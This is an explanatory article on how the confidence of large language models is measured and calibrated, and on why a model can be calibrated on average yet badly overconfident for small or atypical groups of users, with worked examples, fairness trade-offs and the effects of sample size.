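# Is an AI Model's Confidence Usable When It Is Wrong for a Particular Group?

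## Confidence, calibration and when a confidence signal is usable

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give an answer together with its *confidence*, a number or phrase that expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. People use confidence to decide which answers to check, and software uses it to decide which answers to pass to a person. Researchers mostly judge confidence on average over all the questions in a test, so a model can do well even when its confidence is badly wrong for a minority of users. Whether the confidence is still useful to those users depends on how it is wrong.

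*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval. In one question, the model must predict the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die. In the paper's sample exchange, the model answers 78, with a confidence of 0.35 that the true age is within five years of that. Suppose two 25-year-old men ask this question in the same words and get this same reply. One dies at 80. The other has an inherited heart disease, which he did not mention, and dies at 51. The 0.35 may well be right for American men in general, since Michael and colleagues score it against life tables for the whole population. But among men with the disease, the share who die between 73 and 83 could be a tenth of that, and they would get the same reply.

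### How to get a confidence out of a model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. *Token-probability confidence* is confidence calculated from the probability the model assigns to the words or option letter of its answer. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, it is the chosen letter's probability divided by the sum of the probabilities of all four letters. Michael and colleagues used this method on three models and encountered the problem that when a model reasons in writing first, and the reasoning already names option C, the final letter C gets a probability close to 1, however shaky the reasoning was. Hu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that many different strings of words can express the same answer in free text,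 so no single string's probability is the probability of the answer.

The usefulness of a confidence signal also depends on which tokens it is taken from. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads scanned land registers for government offices in Bangladesh. The lowest token probability on an index page predicted very well whether the page contained a mistake. The probability of the first token in each field was nearly useless, because the misread digit in a plot number is often a later one.

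*Verbalised confidence* is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "85% sure". Developers often withhold token probabilities, so this is the practical choice for many commercial models. The stated number depends partly on how the request is worded. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tells the model that 25 means a random guess among four options. Models also round, much as people do. In Michael and colleagues' study, chat models without a reasoning mode gave a multiple of five 91% of the time.

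*Sampling confidence* measures how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, apply it to medical exam questions with four options. They draw ten answers, reshuffling the options each time, and compute the entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. They divide it by log 4, its largest possible value, and subtract the result from 1 to get the confidence. Seven answers for one option and three for another give a confidence of 0.56. Ten identical answers give 1, even if they are all wrong.

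The last kind is *hedging*, where a model expresses uncertainty in its wording without being asked, using phrases such as "I think" or "might". This is the kind an ordinary user sees, but someone has to read the answers to turn it into data. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two raters sort answers into hedged, qualified and assertive, and found no hedge in three quarters of the wrong answers.

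None of these can substitute for another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse.

### Measuring confidence on twenty answers

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. On ten of them its confidence is 90%, and eight of those answers are correct. On the other ten its confidence is 60%, and four are correct. The usual measures then come out like this:

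| Measure | Definition | The twenty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Answers given with confidence c are correct a share c of the time | Fails: 80% correct at 90% confidence, 40% correct at 60% |
| Confidence gap | Average confidence minus accuracy; positive means overconfident | 75% − 60% = +15 points |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence | Half of 0.10 plus half of 0.20 = 0.15 |
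| Brier score | Mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not); lower is better | 0.225 |
| Ranking quality (AUROC) | Chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, ties counting half; 0.5 is no information | 0.71 |
| Deferral | Passing answers below a confidence threshold to a person or another system | With the threshold at 80%, ten answers go to a person |
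| Coverage | Share of questions the system answers itself after deferral | 50%, and 20% of those answers are wrong, against 40% of all twenty |

In symbols, for n answers with confidence p and outcome y, and with n_b of them in bin b:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The Brier score combines reliability and resolution, which the Murphy decomposition separates: Brier score = reliability − resolution + remainder. Reliability is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, here 0.025. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, here 0.040. It grows as the gap in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers widens. The remainder is accuracy times error rate,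 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, and does not depend on the model's stated confidence. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

A model that is correct on 30% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 30% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its ranking quality is only 0.5, because every correct answer has the same confidence as every wrong one. Someone with a hundred of its answers would know that about thirty are right, but not which ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the same example with 60% in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and argue that researchers have paid too much attention to calibration and too little to ranking.

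*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals whose ECEs were too close to tell apart, between 0.036 and 0.043, though the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal. The signal based on consensus among answers still had more than double the resolution of verbalised confidence.

The reverse happened in a mathematics study, where a model's stated chances were much too high but their order was still useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier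 score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its ranking quality was 0.71, and it settled four of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. The ranking figure is rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician with limited computing time would do better to start with the conjectures the model rated most likely than to ignore its ranking.

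Confidence can also fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged the ages of writers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. The models differed reliably in their overall confidence, so a confidence score was mostly a sign of which model had produced it.

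When a system defers on low-confidence answers, mediocre ranking makes it withhold many correct ones. Yona and colleagues collected published values of ranking quality on factual questions, and most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with 25% errors and a ranking quality of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a ranking quality of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The published values come largely from models of the GPT-4 generation, but newer models have similar ranking quality. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had current models analyse decades of satellite data and state a confidence with each answer. Ranking quality was 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.63 for Qwen 3.7 Flash.

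### Three tests for a group

A *group* is any set of cases that share a property, such as a demographic trait, a language, a place, a medical condition or a kind of question. An *atypical user* is someone for whom the answer that suits most people asking the same question is wrong, or whose kind of question is rare in the data. Whether confidence is usable for a group depends on what it is used for, and each use has its own test.

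The *level test* compares a model's average confidence for a group with its accuracy for that group. If a model's confidence averages 90% for speakers of a minority language but it is right only 65% of the time, it fails the test, and a speaker who takes that 90% literally will trust it too much.

The *ranking test* checks whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones within the group. In the same example, the answers at 95% might be right 80% of the time and the answers at 85% only half the time. The numbers are all too high, but a speaker can still use them to choose what to check first. Someone with enough marked answers from the group could also correct them. When the ranking test fails, rescaling doesn't help. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that ranking quality depends only on the order of the numbers, so a rescaling that keeps the order doesn't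 change it. The test has to compare answers only within the group. A model that gives every question in one language low confidence, and gets most of them wrong, can rank well over the whole test even when its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones in that language.

The *threshold test* matters where a system acts on confidence. Someone chooses a cut-off using data from all users so that, for example, 2% of accepted answers are wrong. The test is whether that error rate holds in the group. A group can pass the level test and fail this one. With a cut-off at 80%, accepted answers might average 98% confidence over all users but 82% in the group. Even if both averages match the actual accuracy, 18% of the group's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 2% for users as a whole.

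The Bangladeshi land registers show how hard the threshold test is to run. Munim and colleagues send an index page to a quick check when every field has a lowest token probability of at least 0.99, and to a full review otherwise. Of the 2,702 pages sent to the quick check (52.8% of the total), 19 have errors, so 99.3% are correct. In 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of these pages are correct, but the counts are too small to tell whether those villages really are worse off or the difference is chance. An average village has about 180 such pages, so two wrong ones put it below 99%. If the 19 errors fell at random over 15 villages of equal size, about five villages would get two or more. Checking a 1% error rate takes hundreds of marked answers from the group itself, and small groups seldom have them.

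### What "not calibrated on" can mean

When a model's confidence is unreliable for a group, a common explanation is that nobody calibrated the model on that group. *Recalibration* means adjusting confidence after training, using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A group can miss out on this in several ways.

The group may be absent from the marked answers, as is the case for each new village, which has its own clerks and handwriting. Munim and colleagues found that with a cut-off of 0.965, 99% of the pages that passed were correct in fourteen villages set aside for the purpose. In the test villages the same cut-off gave 98.7%, with an interval of 97.9% to 99.4%, so any loss was slight. The old data cannot show how a new village will behave. Munim and colleagues advise starting a new village on a stricter cut-off and auditing the pages that pass.

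The group may also be present in the data but too small to have much effect on the correction. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) notes that standard recalibration uses only the confidence score. This means that all answers at 90% confidence get the same correction. If five in a hundred of those answers come from the group, the other ninety-five largely determine that correction, and the group's errors may even cancel against opposite errors elsewhere. The data contain information about the group's errors, but the method discards it. One response is *multicalibration*, which requires simultaneous calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap.

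The man with heart disease has a different problem, because nothing in the input shows which group he belongs to. The model receives the same text from him as from the healthy man, so it cannot give them different confidence scores. Even a large set of marked answers from heart patients would not help. Sadi and colleagues create this situation on purpose by deleting the name a question is about. In such cases, a model can lower its confidence for everyone or ask for the missing fact.

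### How well calibrated current models are on average

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis and ran eleven models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. In LifeEval, one of the six sets, they could vary the difficulty of the same question by asking for an age within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For answers within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For answers within twenty years, it was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If so, users whose questions are harder for the model should expect overconfidence for that reason alone.

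Models with a reasoning mode were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the rest. Several of them showed signs of having memorised the public life tables, which may account for part of the difference. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers without such signs.

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, puts 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to fifteen models. A model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen did worse than that. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was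 not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals. A better example is Claude Opus 4.5, which was right more often than the small GPT-5 Nano (74.5% against 70.5%) but had a larger ECE (0.141 against 0.083).

Expected calibration error (ECE) is specific to a model and a task. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured an ECE of 0.45 for GPT-4o on short factual questions, and 0.037 when the same questions came with four answer options.

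Results from autumn 2026 are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, and 83% of those answers were right. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where models tried to name the author of an anonymous text, the Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

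## How a model can be calibrated on average and wrong for a group

Suppose 10,000 users each ask a model one question, and the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. It answers correctly for 94% of the 9,000 typical users but only 54% of the 1,000 atypical users. In total, 8,460 + 540 = 9,000 answers are correct, exactly 90%, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But an atypical user who trusts the 0.90 expects a 10% chance of a wrong answer when the chance is 46%. The confidence gap is +36 points for atypical users and −4 points for typical users, and the two cancel in the average because there are nine times as many typical users.

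### How large a group can disappear in the average

A calibrated model that gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence gets ten of them wrong, and the definition of calibration puts no limit on who receives those ten. Let s be a group's share of the answers at confidence c, and a the group's accuracy. The group's wrong answers are a share s(1 − a) of the total. That cannot exceed the share of all answers that are wrong, which in a calibrated model is 1 − c:

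$$s(1-a) \le 1-c \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-a \le \frac{1-c}{s}$$

If a group receives a share of 1 − c or less of the answers given at confidence c, all of its answers at that level can therefore be wrong while the model stays perfectly calibrated. At 90% confidence, this is possible for a group with up to a tenth of the answers, while a group with a fifth of them can get wrong answers at most half the time. At 99% confidence the limit is 1% of the answers, but people with a disease that affects one user in a thousand are still easily below it. Because only answers at the same confidence level count towards the share, a group that mostly gets low confidence has few answers at 90%, and all of those can be wrong.

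Average calibration can hide a very small group's errors even without opposite errors elsewhere to offset them. If a model gives every answer 90% confidence, but is right 90% of the time for 99% of its users and never right for the remaining 1%, its overall accuracy is 89.1%. Its ECE is 0.009, about a quarter of the average for models with a reasoning mode on LifeEval.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a set of patients, and 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one half of the set could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. Groups can also be kinds of question. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a perfectly calibrated model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US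 state capitals.

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open language model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed a sampling confidence for each answer. Over all 5,000, confidence was close to accuracy. When they split the people by nationality, confidence was still satisfactory for Americans and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Mistral-7B is an old model, but the pattern is common. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* presents a method that learns a map of such errors, with results for twelve models on four benchmarks. Some model-benchmark pairs had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, while others had much the same error throughout.

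### Why one recalibration curve cannot repair it

Standard recalibration works from the confidence score alone. Temperature scaling adjusts the score with a single number, the temperature. In the simplest case, it divides the score's log-odds by the temperature, so a temperature above 1 pulls high confidence down towards 50%. Isotonic regression instead fits a rising curve to answers marked right or wrong.

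Every answer in the example has a score of 0.90, so they all get the same new score x. The confidence gap becomes x − 0.94 for typical users and x − 0.54 for atypical ones. These gaps differ by 40 points whatever x is.

The Brier score over all users is 0.09 + (x − 0.90)², which is lowest at x = 0.90, so a method that minimises it would leave x at 0.90. Setting x to 0.54 would give atypical users an accurate number, but the number would be 40 points too low for typical users, and the Brier score would rise from 0.09 to 0.22. Marking more answers would not help either, because it would only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise.

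A single correction curve can help a group to the extent that the group's answers have different scores from everyone else's. If most of the answers at 0.70 came from atypical users, the correction at 0.70 would mostly reflect their accuracy. Where the group's scores are the same as everyone else's, the correction needs a second input, such as group membership or a feature of the question that is correlated with membership. Multicalibration algorithms use such inputs.

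### What calibration within groups promises

With that second input, the model could report 0.94 to typical users and 0.54 to atypical ones, and it would be calibrated within both groups. But 0.54 is still an average, so if the model is right 90% of the time for half of the atypical users and 18% of the time for the other half, it is calibrated for the atypical group as a whole and off by 36 points for every person in it.

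*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, describes how a lender could exploit average calibration. The lender could assign every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members would be turned down with the rest. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would like to protect every subgroup, but they note that this would take essentially perfect predictions, and a small sample does not contain enough information to make them, so someone has to decide which groups to check.

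Calibration within a group also does not guarantee good ranking. If 54% of atypical answers are correct, a model that reports 0.54 for every one of them is calibrated on that group, but its scores do not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration and good ranking are still compatible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes two constructed groups in which the predicted event happens to two thirds and one third of the people. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups and ranks people equally well in each.

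### The conflict with equal error rates

Calibration within groups conflicts with another common idea of fairness. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a US defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Other analysts replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

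Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can rarely meet three conditions at once. The score must be calibrated within each group. The average score must be the same in both groups among people to whom the event happens, and also among people to whom it does not. They call the last two conditions balance, and treat them as a generalisation of equal error rates.

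The proof is short, and it carries over directly if the event is "the answer is correct". The *base rate*, the share of cases in which the event happens, is then the model's accuracy for the group. Call it r. Let y be the average confidence on right answers and x the average confidence on wrong ones. In a calibrated group, average confidence equals accuracy:

$$(1-r)\,x + r\,y = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

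The right-hand side is 15.7 for typical users and 1.17 for atypical ones, so x and y cannot both be the same across the two groups. If wrong answers get an average confidence of 0.50 in both groups, right answers must average 0.97 for typical users and 0.57 for atypical ones. The only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, where every right answer gets 100% confidence and every wrong one gets 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data come close to one of these exceptions.

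Good forecasts can fail the balance conditions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts ten days of winter weather a year ahead, giving an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The forecasts were as good as anyone could ask, because nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance. Yet the sunny days in the first city had an 80% forecast of rain, and those in the second only 20%.

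*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated score can sometimes satisfy just one of the balance conditions, but only by getting worse for the group it serves better. For a random share of that group, the system reports the group's average instead of the individual score. This does not work in the example with averages of 0.97 and 0.57 on right answers. Even if the system replaced every individual score for typical users with their group's average, their right answers would still average 0.94, far above 0.57.

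Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. It had little downside when predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults. When predicting income, it equalised one kind of error between men and women but widened the gap in the other. It was impossible to use on the third dataset, COMPAS.

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) avoid part of the conflict by requiring calibration of the score but equal error rates only for the decisions made with a cut-off. This is possible when the score separates the cases well enough. For a cut-off of 0.80 in the example, their formula requires that it be possible in each group to accept about 80% of the right answers while accepting no more than 24% of the wrong ones. That takes a ranking quality of at least 0.78 within each group, which is about the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found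 for factual questions, so some models would qualify and others would not. Even with equal error rates, the accepted answers would be less reliable for atypical users, with about 20% wrong compared with about 2% for typical users.

### Which condition matters for a language model

The model that reports 0.90 to everyone meets both balance conditions perfectly. Its right answers average 0.90 in both groups, and so do its wrong ones. An auditor who compared only error rates would therefore approve it. With a cut-off at 0.80, it compares with the group-calibrated model as follows:

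| | 0.90 for everyone | 0.94 for typical, 0.54 for atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap, typical users | −4 points | 0 |
| Confidence gap, atypical users | +36 points | 0 |
| Right answers passed to a person, typical users | 0% | 0% |
| Right answers passed to a person, atypical users | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted, typical users | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted, atypical users | 100% | 0% |
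| Accepted answers that are wrong, typical users | 6% | 6% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong, atypical users | 46% | None accepted |

If people read a model's confidence as the probability that its answer is right, the model should stay calibrated within each group. The drawback is that atypical users wait for a person even when the model's answer was right. Better ranking of answers within the group would reduce these waits, because some of the right answers could then score above the cut-off.

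Developers could also remove the conflict by raising the model's accuracy for atypical users to 94%. The base rate here is the model's own accuracy, so the two groups would then have equal base rates. This isn't possible for a criminal risk tool like COMPAS, which cannot change how often people reoffend.

### How many marked answers it takes to see the problem

So far the accuracies were given. In practice someone has to estimate them from marked answers, and small groups have few. To estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence in the statistical sense, takes

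$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

marked answers. That is for one bin of similar confidence. Ten bins need 2,460 answers from the group, and if the group is 1% of users, a random sample has to contain about 246,000 answers. Even that assumes the group's answers are spread evenly over the bins. Many models put nearly all their answers between 90 and 100, which leaves the lower bins almost empty.

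An auditor who can recognise members of the group can sample them directly, which removes the factor of a hundred. The level test needs even fewer answers because it doesn't use bins, and 246 answers from the group are enough to estimate the model's average accuracy for that group to within 5 points. Very large gaps show up in even smaller samples. If a model is right 90% of the time, it has only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer of 20 answers right. If it is right 54% of the time, the chance is about 95%. An auditor who can identify atypical users would therefore usually need only 20 marked answers from them to expose the 36-point gap in the example.

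Finer comparisons need much more data, as two studies by Petersen and colleagues show. In one, a model predicts reoffending from the records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia. A fifth of the records served as test data, and the researchers compared 41 overlapping groups with at least 100 test cases each. The uncertainty was too large to tell whether the model was fair to any of the smaller groups. In the other study, a model predicts depression from a national registry, with roughly 160,000 people in the test data and at least 2,000 in each group. The model was clearly worse calibrated for some groups, which tended to be the small ones.

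### Why small groups look worse calibrated than they are

ECE also tends to come out too high in small samples. It uses absolute differences, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE for this reason.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, work out how large the effect is. If the true difference in a bin is zero and the estimate has a standard error σ, the average absolute difference is

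$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

If a bin holds 20 answers and the model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore show a calibration error of about 7 points on average. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the error falls to about 0.7 points. A group with a hundredth as much data as another will appear ten times worse calibrated, even if the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

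The effect shrinks as the true error grows, because the estimates then rarely fall on the other side of zero. In an illustration by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, a true error of 1.0 point is measured as 2.5 on average, and a true error of 4.5 as 4.7. They also tested a well-calibrated model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its measured error was 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand in a sample of 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of 12.0 per thousand in the small samples.

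*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures a language model's expected calibration error (ECE) on repeated samples of different sizes from WinoBias, a test for gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 for samples of 50 and 0.240 for samples of 500. The true error is so large that the bias from using small samples adds only about two points. The scatter between samples is a bigger concern, with a standard deviation of 0.038 for samples of 50. The standard deviation for samples of 500 was 0.008, but this is too low because the whole set has only 771 items, so samples of that size overlap heavily.

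One way to compare groups fairly is to cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) reduces the test images of light-skinned patients to the number available for dark-skinned patients. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the full and reduced sets, although both contained only light-skinned patients. Another way is to estimate the bias and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes. The best correction that Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested lowered the heart-attack model's error in samples of 500 from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, which is closer to the large-sample figure but still too high.

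The plain confidence gap avoids the problem because it can be positive or negative, so chance deviations cancel over repeated samples. But it can miss errors that cancel within the group, such as overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 60%. Even so, for a small group, the gap with an interval around it is a safer first measure than ECE.

### Why the Brier score penalises a group for hard questions

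The Brier score needs no bins, which makes it tempting for small groups. But it depends heavily on accuracy. If a model gives answers a confidence p and a share q of them are correct, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term on the right measures calibration. The second remains even when confidence is exactly right, and it is largest at an accuracy of 50%. Hoessly (2025) compares the two effects in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Stating a probability that is 10 points off raises the expected score by 0.01. If the stated probabilities are exactly right, moving the true probability from 10% to 20% raises the score by 0.07, as does a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. A group with harder questions can therefore have a much worse Brier score even if the model is equally well calibrated for both groups.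 Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores across populations.

Averaged over all answers, the first term is the reliability from the Murphy decomposition. The second averages to the remainder minus the resolution, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives. With Q for the overall accuracy:

$$\text{average of } q(1-q) \;=\; Q(1-Q) \;-\; \text{average of } (q-Q)^2$$

For the model that reports 0.90 to everyone, the terms are:

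| | Reliability | Resolution | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0564 | 0.0580 |
| Atypical users | 0.1296 | 0 | 0.2484 | 0.3780 |
| All users | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

Atypical users have a Brier score of 0.3780, more than six times that of typical users, but most of the difference comes from lower accuracy. If the model's confidence for them were 0.54 instead, their score would fall only to 0.2484. They would also do better than they do now, scoring 0.25, if they ignored the model's confidence and assumed a 50% chance that each answer was right.

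Comparing reliability alone would solve the accuracy problem, but small samples inflate estimates of reliability just as they inflate ECE. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated sets of 250 forecasts with a known reliability of 0.034. The usual estimate was too high by 0.003 on average, and so was the estimate of resolution. A model can therefore appear worse calibrated for a small group, and better at ranking its cases, than it is.

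The last row of the table shows that pooling the groups hides the problem. The average reliability within the two groups is 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.1296 = 0.0144. For all users together, reliability is zero, and the 0.0144 moves into the remainder, where it looks like ordinary uncertainty. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this part the *grouping loss*, which measures how much the true accuracy varies among answers with the same confidence.

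Even a direct estimate of the grouping loss can look harmless, because it weights each group by its size. In the birth-date test, Chen and colleagues estimated the loss at 0.002 or more, out of a total Brier score of 0.114, although confidence was far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. If a model is 90% confident but always wrong about a group that makes up 1% of cases, that group adds only 0.008 to the loss.

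## Why models are more overconfident on rare inputs

In the birth-date test by Chen and colleagues, Mistral-7B's confidence was far off for Indian and Chinese people, about whom it had probably seen less text. Rarity in the training data is one of the better-studied causes of overconfidence. The usual formulation of the idea comes from Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), who in *Beyond Confidence* borrowed the concept of typicality from psychology, where a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin. They argue that a model should report how atypical an input is compared with its training data, along with its confidence.

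### Measuring atypicality

For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, they define the atypicality of an input x as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

Here P(x | y) is how common an input like x is among examples of class y. The formula uses the class that fits best, so a photo of a dog is atypical only if it would be unusual in every class, including dogs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate P(x | y) by fitting a bell-shaped distribution for each class to the network's internal representations of its training images. A class can also be rare, and its atypicality is minus the logarithm of its share of the training examples.

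For a language model, a prompt's atypicality is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. This measure is rough because it sums over tokens, so a long prompt tends to score as more atypical than a short one on the same subject.

Confidence and atypicality together give four combinations, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues illustrate with pictures:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
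|---|---|---|
| Typical input | Usually reliable (a golden retriever) | Ambiguous (a hog in a comic book, which fits two classes) |
| Atypical input | Possibly far too confident (a toy hog) | Untrustworthy (an origami hog) |

### Lower accuracy at the same confidence

Their central finding is that predictions for atypical inputs are right less often than predictions made with similar confidence for typical inputs. They tested ResNet50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. ECE was 0.021 on the most typical fifth of the photos and 0.078 on the most atypical fifth. The fifths are the same size, so the small-sample bias in ECE cannot account for the difference.

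Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, found the same thing in a much larger set of models. They measured how far each image was from its ten nearest neighbours, then matched images from sparse and dense regions so that both sets had the same average confidence. In over 80% of 504 ImageNet models, accuracy differed significantly between the two sets, and most models were less accurate on the images from sparse regions. The difference tended to be larger in more accurate models, and temperature scaling barely reduced it.

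The proposed explanation is overfitting. Training raises the probability the model gives to the right label on every training example, including unusual ones. In a dense region, a new image resembles many that the model has learned, so the model does about as well as it did in training. In a sparse region, the model has fitted only a few examples, and what it learned from them may not apply to a new image. The accuracy gap between training images and new ones was 31.67 points in sparse regions and 0.6 points in dense ones. Confidence formed in training is therefore much too high for new images in sparse regions.

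### A theorem for logistic regression

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple case, logistic regression with two classes. The inputs have d features and follow a standard bell-shaped distribution around zero. The true probability of class 1 is

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(\beta^* \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where β* is a list of d true coefficients. The model has the correct form and estimates the coefficients from n examples. Atypicality is half the squared distance from the centre. The true coefficients must be small, d/n must be small, and n must be large. If we sort the inputs into K equal bands from most to least typical and write G for the average confidence gap in each band, then

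$$0 \le G_1 < G_2 < \dots < G_K$$

Models are more overconfident on rare inputs because noise in the training examples makes the fitted coefficients too large. At the centre this has no effect, since the model predicts 50% whatever the coefficients are. Further out, the error in the coefficients is multiplied by the distance from the centre. If every coefficient is 25% too large, the model predicts 62% at a point where the true probability is 60%. Twice as far out in the same direction, it predicts 73% when the true probability is 69%.

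At a confidence level u, the gap is approximately C(u) × d/n, where n is the number of examples and C(u) depends on u but not on n. Noise averages out over more examples, so doubling n roughly halves the gap.

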